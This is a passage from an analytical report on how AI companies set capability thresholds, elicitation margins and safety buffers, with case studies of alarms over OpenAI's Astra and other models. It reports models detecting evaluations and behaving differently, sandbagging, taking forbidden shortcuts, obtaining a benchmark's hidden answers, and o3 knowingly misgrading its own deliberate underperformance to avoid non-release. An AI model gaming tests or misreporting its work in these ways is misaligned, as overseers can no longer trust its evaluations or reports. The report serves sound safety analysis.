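Whether a test understates the danger depends on who might use the model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a realistic attacker as the standard. At a minimum, testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and they had to consider what scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting could add.

Less skilled users may get less out of a model than the testers do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices often did worse with the models' help than the models did alone. If the threat is a novice with a chatbot, a model's benchmark score may already overstate what that person can do with it, and the company has little reason to adjust the score upward. A skilled hacking group with its own software, however, may get more out of the model than the company's testers did. A company that worries about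 both kinds of user needs a separate allowance for each.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model may underperform on a test of ability, or it may act more safely and cooperatively than it would in ordinary use. Only underperformance widens the elicitation gap, but most of the published evidence is about models acting more safely and cooperatively.

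Models seem to recognise tests more often than they used to. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in models from an experimental training run. In a joint study with OpenAI, Apollo found that reasoning about being tested increased while OpenAI was training o3 and newer models to be more capable, so developers may get more of it without intending to.

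Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave one of them, Kimi K2.6, a score of 60% (The Next Web, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute separately warned policymakers that methods for monitoring models were improving too slowly to keep up with the models. Besides using fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and use and audits them adversarially, according to its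 *How we measure alignment* (2026).

The trend isn't uniform. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed fewer tests or just mentioned fewer of those it noticed.

Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness of being tested by examining a model's internal activity. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32–36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about how the choices changed. Nobody can use the 43% to correct a score without knowing the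 direction and size of the effect.

Experiments that measure the effect give mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one might expect. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions.

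*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that found a much stronger reaction to a general notice. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

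There is less evidence about tests of ability. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models seemed weaker on safety-focused tests than on capability-focused ones. Recognising a test can also raise a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified a web-search benchmark and obtained its hidden answers.

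Testers also cannot fully trust a model to report its own underperformance. In one scenario, Apollo Research asked o3 to grade a record of itself deliberately underperforming, and told it that it would not be released if the underperformance was discovered. In rare cases, o3 knowingly gave the wrong grade.

Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's score, so a company can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points. It makes more sense to widen the range of plausible scores. A wider range could trigger safeguards under the cannot-rule-out rule but would not affect an alert based on the company's best estimate.

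More realistic tests may help. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, proposes testing a new model on real conversations from a recent product, with identifying details removed. This is a promising way to learn how a model usually behaves, but it would probably reveal less about dangerous capabilities, because few ordinary conversations involve an expert working hard to misuse the model.

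### What the gap does to the timing

Suppose a company has set its capability threshold at 70% on a hacking test. Its latest checkpoint scores 45%, and scores rise by 5 points a month. The company doesn't know how much more a skilled attacker could get out of the model, so it considers adding a margin of 15 points to every score. With the margin, a measured score of 55% would count as 70%, so the model would reach the threshold in month 2 instead of month 5.

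| Real elicitation gap | Month a skilled attacker could reach 70% | Alarm without a margin (month 5) | Alarm with a 15-point margin (month 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 1 month late | 2 months early |
| 15 points | 2 | 3 months late | On time |
| 25 points | 0 | 5 months late | 2 months late |

"On time" here means only that the alarm sounds as the model crosses the threshold. The company would still need to add a safety buffer to the margin so that it has time to build safeguards.

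Compute-equivalent gains can also express the gap as time. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, a gain of 5 equals about nine months of progress and a gain of 20 about sixteen. If a company's testers missed a technique that provides such a gain, its estimate of the model's capabilities could be that far behind. This is close to a worst case, since competent testers will have tried the common techniques and most gains apply only to certain tasks.

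A fixed margin is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but it treats careful and careless tests alike. It can also produce impossible scores, since adding 15 points to 90% gives 105%. And if testers know the margin is the same for everyone, they gain nothing by working harder to draw out the model's abilities, while a low score still spares the company extra work.

The company could instead spend longer on elicitation to find out what this particular model can do, but training continues in the meantime. Suppose the testers start in month 1 with a checkpoint that scores 50%, and spend six weeks raising its score to 60%. That closes most of the gap to the 65% a skilled attacker could get from that checkpoint. By then the newest checkpoint is 7.5 points better, so the same attacker could get 72.5% from it. The company would already have a model above the threshold when the testers reported a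 score well below it.

The third option is to escalate on a score below the line when there is a specific reason to distrust the score, such as testers having only two days or the model refusing a third of the tasks. This avoids many false alarms, but it depends on the testers admitting that their work was inadequate.

The best approach is probably to add a margin to the measured score and shrink it as testing improves. A company might add 20 points to a score from a plain benchmark run, 10 once testers have fine-tuned the model and given it good tools, and 5 after outside experts have also tried to raise the score. A score of 52% on the plain run would set off an alarm, but a score of 55% after careful testing would not. The first alarm should lead only to better tests and cheap interim safeguards. This also gives the company a reason to pay for good elicitation, because that is the only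 way to reduce the margin.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues similarly suggested using a safety buffer, mainly to account for techniques that people might discover after a model's release. Testing before release cannot fully cover these techniques.

### When every model becomes suspect

One objection is that nobody can put an upper limit on a model's hidden ability, because nobody can prove that a clever prompt or an undiscovered tool won't make a harmless model dangerous. If a company has to allow for any ability that might exist, every model counts as over the threshold and the tests are pointless.

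This objection applies to an unlimited allowance, but companies can set limits. Anthropic's old policy covered only "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those available to a moderately resourced group without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. It also excluded surprising advances, so testers didn't have to rule out every conceivable discovery. These limits let a company clear some models, though they involve judgement and could exclude too much, especially if a well-funded state is among the likely attackers.

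Model size also matters because, as Davidson and colleagues note, many techniques for improving performance work only on models that are large enough. A small model that fails every task, even with good tools, deserves much less suspicion of hidden ability than a large one that fails because it keeps refusing.

A company can also base the margin on its own record. It could retest each model six months after release with the best techniques then available, and compare the new score with the original. If the last three models gained 6, 9 and 12 points (invented figures), a 15-point margin would be reasonable and a 40-point margin would need special justification. Three models are a small sample, and a breakthrough could exceed anything in the record, so the company would have to revise the margin as it learned more.

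Deliberate underperformance is harder to bound in this way, because a model that hides its ability could in principle hide any amount of it. One partial check is to predict the score from the model's training computation and its results on similar but harmless tasks. If a model writes excellent software but fails simple hacking exercises, the company should escalate until it can explain the difference. If the score is close to the prediction, there is little reason to add more than the usual margin. However, this check would miss a model that also underperformed on the harmless tasks.

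## Whether capabilities grow faster than safeguards can be built

A margin for the elicitation gap helps a company estimate what its model can do today. But safeguards take weeks or months to build, and by the time they work, the company may have a much more capable model. The safety buffer between the alert threshold and the capability threshold has to cover that growth too.

### How wide the buffer has to be

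In the worst case, a checkpoint scores just under the alert threshold, the next day's training takes the model past it, and nobody finds out until the next test. Lead time begins only when someone escalates the finding, but a company that wants enough of it has to count from the last test below the threshold until safeguards are in place. That period is T + A + S, where T is the longest gap between tests, A is the time it takes to assess a result, and S is the time it takes to put safeguards in place.

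With three months between tests, one month of assessment and three months of safeguard work, the company has to plan for seven months. Its models will improve during that time even if it buys no more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, effective compute grows about 2.8-fold (6^(7/12)) in seven months.

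The elicitation gap comes on top. If a skilled user can get as much out of a model as the testers would get from one with twice the effective compute, the buffer has to be twice as wide, or about 5.7-fold. In general:

safety buffer = g^((T + A + S)/12) × E

Here g is the yearly growth factor, the times are in months, and E is the elicitation allowance. If the capability threshold corresponded to 100 units of effective compute (an invented figure), the alert threshold would have to be about 18 units.

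Growth in training compute widens the buffer further. Only the sixfold rate in the table is an estimate, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth in seven months | Buffer with a twofold elicitation allowance | Time to a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× (efficiency alone) | 2.8× | 5.7× | 9.3 months |
| 9× (training compute also grows by half) | 3.6× | 7.2× | 7.6 months |
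| 24× (training compute also grows fourfold) | 6.4× | 12.8× | 5.2 months |

The last column shows how soon a fourfold trigger like the one in Anthropic's old policy would require full testing. In the first two rows, the policy's separate six-month rule would usually have required it sooner.

A company can't do much about the growth rate, but it can shorten the seven months. Testing every month instead of every three would cut the buffer from 5.7-fold to 4.2-fold. Starting safeguard work while the finding is still preliminary, so that building and assessment overlap, would instead cut it to 4.9-fold. This reduction is modest because the assessment in this example takes only a month, and it would be larger if the assessment took longer. With a four-month assessment, a company that waited for confirmation would need an 8.9-fold buffer, while one that started at once would still need only 4.9-fold,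 provided it didn't have to redo the work.

### How fast models have improved

METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for a task at which a model succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

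The size of the buffer depends heavily on which of these growth rates is used. Over seven months, the horizon would grow 2.1-fold at the slowest rate, 3.1-fold at the middle one and 5.3-fold at the fastest. A company with a capability threshold of eight-hour tasks would therefore need an alert threshold of 3.8, 2.6 or 1.5 hours, respectively, before any allowance for elicitation. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so none of these rates is a good guide to progress in biology.

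Scores on a single kind of test can rise much faster than effective compute. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected upcoming models to continue this trend. A sixfold yearly efficiency gain would have raised effective compute by only about 1.6-fold in those three months. Comparing the two models is slightly unfair because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is specialised for coding and GPT-5 is not. Still, a company that sizes its buffer in effective compute could badly misjudge how quickly a particular dangerous skill will improve.

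The rise also averages about 16 points a month. At that pace, a seven-month buffer would have to be 114 points wide, which is impossible on a test scored out of 100. The company would need a harder test or a much shorter cycle.

AI models kept getting better at hacking in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Within about a month of Mythos' unveiling, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the two results are practically the same.

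Progress may also be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

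That range is too wide to plan with. If the acceleration applied to the sixfold efficiency gain, seven months of growth would be 3.2-fold at the bottom of the range, 8.1-fold at double the pace, and about 21-fold at the top. Outsiders will struggle to narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

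### Whether anyone can forecast the growth

The rate at which capabilities grow seems easier to estimate than the level a particular model has reached. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A company with an alert threshold can therefore work out how wide its buffer should be, but may not know whether its model is already inside it.

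METR's intervals support the same conclusion. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. If time horizons double every 131 days, the trend would take about five months to rise from the estimate to the top of that interval.

Measuring AI capabilities has become harder. A notice added in May 2026 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that measuring such capabilities was becoming more difficult.

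A steady trend can also hide steps of unequal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. For models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improves at a constant rate will seem to improve rapidly in the first range and then slow down.

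A model's capabilities can seem to jump suddenly on tests that it passes only by completing every step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model has the same independent chance of success at each. At 85% per step, it completes the whole attack about 0.5% of the time. At 95%, it completes it 19% of the time. Someone who looked only at completed attacks would see a sudden jump, while someone who recorded how far the model got would have expected it. Real attacks are less regular, because a model may retry a failed step or get stuck repeatedly at the same one. But tracking partial progress takes little extra work, and a company that doesn't do it will be surprised more often than necessary.

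Experienced forecasters have been surprised too. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By March 5, when she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

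Taken literally, that is a 2.4-fold increase in one release, compared with the 3.1-fold growth the 131-day trend implies over seven months. However, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true jump could have been negligible or very large, and Cotra didn't take the exact figure literally either.

Forecasts of more distant milestones have moved even more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a company would rather rely entirely on automated AI researchers than on a team of the best human ones. As late as August, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of which was redacted, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed down. That single assessment moved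 their dates earlier by a year or more.

Ramez Naam thinks the extrapolations are far too aggressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

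The slower growth is the more important part of Naam's argument here. If models were always 33 times worse at real work than at benchmarks, a company could adjust its thresholds and keep the same buffer. If real-world ability also grows more slowly, the buffer can be narrower. But I would be reluctant to narrow it on this evidence, because it covers only a few months of office and research work, and because an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need an 80% success rate.

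### How long safeguards take

Few public figures exist for how long safeguards take to build, and they vary greatly. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before training its next model is at the short end. The delay was only the extra time the company allowed itself to improve security and alignment, so the work as a whole probably took longer.

The table shows how the buffer depends on build time, again assuming three months between tests, one month of assessment, sixfold yearly growth and a twofold elicitation allowance.

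| Work | Time to build | Total period | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security and alignment work before its next model | At least 6 weeks | 5.5 months | 4.5× |
| Safeguards in the worked example | 3 months | 7 months | 5.7× |
| Anthropic's internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards | About 8 months | 12 months | 12× |
| Protection of model weights against state-backed attackers | 2 years (an illustration) | 28 months | About 130× |

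An alert threshold can give enough warning for the first two. It is close to useless for the last, because a company would have to raise an alert when a model was less than a hundredth of the way to the capability threshold. For safeguards that take years, the company has to start work without waiting for a test result, or accept that it may need to stop development while it builds them.

How long an assessment will take is also uncertain. METR's time-horizon measurements require about 1,000 runs, which in theory should take a day. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

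Harder questions take much longer to answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15, and still could not say for certain whether they had crossed it.

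### Models at work before release

A company that times its safeguards to the release date will have them too late for dangers that begin before release. If staff start using a model the day after training ends and customers get it on day 90, safeguards that take 90 days to build will be ready in time for customers but 89 days late for theft or harm inside the company.

Internal use can also speed up the growth that the buffer has to cover. If a company uses each new model to help build the next one, its estimate of g may be out of date. If it planned for 2.8-fold growth over seven months and the pace then doubled, its models would grow that much in three and a half months. The next scheduled test would have taken place only two weeks earlier, and the testers would still be assessing the results.

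Amodei's legislative proposals, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block the training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports both ideas but expects the decisions to involve contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

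### Waiting a fixed time instead

Amodei also proposes a rule that needs no test result. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment, and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

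A fixed wait avoids several problems with triggers. Testers have no reason to play down a score, because the wait applies whatever they find. Nobody has to forecast how capable the model will be. An outsider who knows when training ended can also work out when the wait should end.

Fourteen days is enough for a time-horizon measurement if everything goes well, but not for the one-month assessment in the worked example. Ninety days would cover that assessment, and three months of safeguard work if the company started on the first day. However, the proposed wait restricts only one use of the model. Staff could still use it for other work, and someone could still steal it, so the wait does little about the risks of hacking or biological weapons.

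How much would such waits slow things down? The AI Futures Project has modelled them, along with Anthropic's training delay. Lifland gives these median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

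The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only an estimated two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model used for this estimate slightly understates the effect. Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so it can start the training run with better methods. The delay still helps if the next model would itself need better security, because engineers get the full six weeks to work on it before training begins. But it gives them almost no extra time to prepare for a danger that is still several models away.

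Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. These results broadly agree with Lifland's, but both sets rely on that group's model and would share its mistakes. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide an extra year or two.

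Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. Even if Anthropic needed six more generations of models once AI began to improve itself, which Häggström regards as optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland calls 14 days "non-negligible", partly because it lets a company practise waiting. But the AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. It also prefers limiting the computing power companies devote to research to blocking models that reach a capability threshold.

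Amodei rejects a pause. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he described even six weeks as "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, a 90-day wait could use up most of a company's lead if its competitors did not have to wait too, which is a good reason to require the wait by law.

A fixed wait can guarantee testers a minimum period, and crossing an alert threshold during that period could extend it. The weak point is deciding which models the wait applies to. Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day rule generously assume that it covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could make ten small upgrades, none significant on its own, and never have to wait. The rule would prevent this if it counted the total improvement since the last model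 that went through a wait, as Anthropic's old testing rule did with effective compute.

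## How early alarms have turned out so far

Companies have raised only a handful of public alarms over unconfirmed findings. OpenAI's alarm over Astra is the best documented, and one of the few that a company later confirmed.

### Astra, from first tests to release

OpenAI got its worrying results in the first days of August 2026. On the evening of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in hacking. It announced this the next day, giving the news first to Axios. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official confirmed that the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release.

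OpenAI said it made the announcement to be open about a "potential shift in capabilities". It also cited a precedent from June 2025, when it described how it was preparing as its models approached the High level in biology. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was proud it was "erring on the side of caution" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*).

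On August 18, much of the work on Astra was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that day that the company "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk, which could have led some readers to think the question was settled. OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary. On August 28, it restarted a large training run it had been holding back, and on September 1, 25 days after the announcement, it confirmed that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

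### What the later tests added

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead.

The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. A success rate based on 20 tasks has a wide margin of error, but the two new flaws are strong evidence regardless, because a model can't have memorised something that nobody had published. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's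 maintainers, who can check that they are real.

The expert assessments matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra succeeded against the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to try again with the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

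Extra time can improve a finding, as it did in the browser test. If the experts had stopped at the first success, they would have based their judgement on an easier target than the real one.

The decisive evidence came from OpenAI's own staff, and outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a difference of 23 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8 points. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems, these results alone would not have confirmed that Astra had reached it. They don't contradict OpenAI's finding either, because a success is stronger evidence than a failure, and OpenAI's experts let Astra use up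 to 64 assisting agents for more than a day.

It is also possible that Astra was still below the threshold on August 6. OpenAI continued some training under stricter controls during August, so the version it tested later may have been more capable than the one that prompted the alarm.

### How much of the delay came from the alarm

OpenAI was already slowing down when it raised the alarm, because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Earlier in the week of the alarm, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September a spokesperson attributed the delay in Astra's release partly to the pause after the break-in and partly to extra time spent making the launch safe. Nobody outside the company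 can say how much the alarm added to the delay.

The alarm led OpenAI to add monitoring, tighten security and partly pause work on Astra before the finding was confirmed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the rule for confirmed findings had no visible effect. If OpenAI needed all 27 days between the early announcement and the release to prepare the safeguards, waiting for confirmation on September 1 to start would have delayed the release by more than three weeks, to September 28 at the earliest.

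A company that decides for itself when a finding is confirmed could delay confirmation until its safeguards are ready, and so never have to halt. I know of no evidence that OpenAI did this, but an outsider would see the same sequence of announcements either way.

### Critics of the Astra notice

Some critics thought OpenAI should have raised an alarm sooner, over a different model. Two weeks before the Astra notice, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune that a model involved in the July break-in looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that it did on a plain reading of the rules. But he pointed out that the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the July incident qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the rating.

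The more capable of the two models in that incident was an internal research prototype. OpenAI (2026) deactivated it and promised a review under the Preparedness Framework, but did not publish a rating for it at the time. In its August notice, the company said it had rated earlier models High, but the only one it named was GPT-5.6 Sol. If the prototype met the definition of Critical, OpenAI missed the first Critical model and raised the alarm over the second.

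There had been other grounds for concern. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued in July that benchmarks and expert assessments already implied that leading models could carry out such an attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a technical report from OpenAI later showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. So although the Astra notice came before the confirmation, the danger may already have been present by then.

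Others thought the response was too small. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wants governments to stop development of such systems altogether (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

Some people also suspect that warnings like this are advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accused a competitor of this, and Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports his comments on Anthropic's most capable model for hacking. Critics could easily make the same charge about Astra. Security teams who read that a model may be able to break into well-protected systems also learn that it could help them find their own weaknesses, and Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity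 as a critical source of revenue.

The later tests support the finding, and a commercial motive doesn't make it wrong. Such warnings also aren't clearly good for business. Axios reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to tone down his warnings, which suggests they didn't see them as effective marketing. Another investor found the company's warnings credible.

### Claude Opus 4

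The earliest and best-timed of these alarms was Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had judged after testing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that it did not need ASL-3, but expected that a model in the near future might, so it started preparing the safeguards then.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on the most important tests. Anthropic had not determined that the new model needed ASL-3 protections, but could no longer rule this out. Because the company had prepared early, the safeguards were in place on the day of release. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that acting early let the company develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

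Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said the model might turn out to be below the threshold. It has not published a firm answer. According to Holden Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence nine months later that the risk was high, and in a later description of its work Anthropic continued to call applying the ASL-3 protections "a precautionary decision". The company now has little reason to settle the question, because it has more capable models to test and its current policy requires protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whether or not Opus 4 was above the threshold.

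### ChatGPT agent and the biology rating

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models might reach the High level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The next month, it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with a browser and other tools, and treated it as High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) later presented this as the warning coming true, since the agent "did indeed rate 'high'". But OpenAI had assigned the rating as a precaution, so the rating formally repeated the warning without confirming it.

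The rating was still precautionary 14 months later, when OpenAI released Astra. The company runs four tests for the High level in biology and sets a threshold for each based on how well human experts do. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates an upper limit on its ability by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| What the test covers | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's line |
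|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra is above the line on three tests if refusals count as correct, but on only two if they don't. OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests in the table because models may now be too good for them to be informative. That would leave one test where Astra is above the line and one where it is below. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra independently, recorded its highest virology score yet, but Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two other biology tests.

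OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", so after more than a year and several new models, it still treats the original question as open. The precaution may well be right, but giving later models the same rating adds little evidence that the first one deserved it.

### The Gemini 2.5 alerts

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for help with hacking. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company judged both models to be still below the critical level. After the hacking alert, it planned to test more often and speed up work on protections.

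These alarms are harder to judge than the others because an alert is a forecast about later models. The fair test is whether a later model reached the critical level within the period the safety buffer was meant to cover, but outsiders don't know how wide the buffers are.

### Two more alarms, and the case of Mythos

OpenAI's December 2025 warning about hacking was also a forecast, and it came true. After its models' capture-the-flag scores jumped, the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High capability level. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, and has since retired its old tests for that level because newer models get nearly everything right.

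The forecast was correct, but there was still a dispute over the safeguards. Fortune reported that outside experts accused OpenAI of releasing that first model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the required protections against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its rules required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that this model had not been shown to do so.

Anthropic's doubts about automated AI research, which it reported in February 2026, have lasted longer. METR's review in November did not settle them, and Anthropic has repeatedly redefined the threshold in the meantime. A company may have good reasons to change a definition, but doing so makes it harder to tell whether the original alarm was correct.

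Anthropic's Mythos models fit the pattern less well. The company warned about what Mythos could already do rather than about an unconfirmed result, and in June it released what Axios calls a safer version. The UK AI Security Institute's results with Mythos Preview supported the warning, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing.

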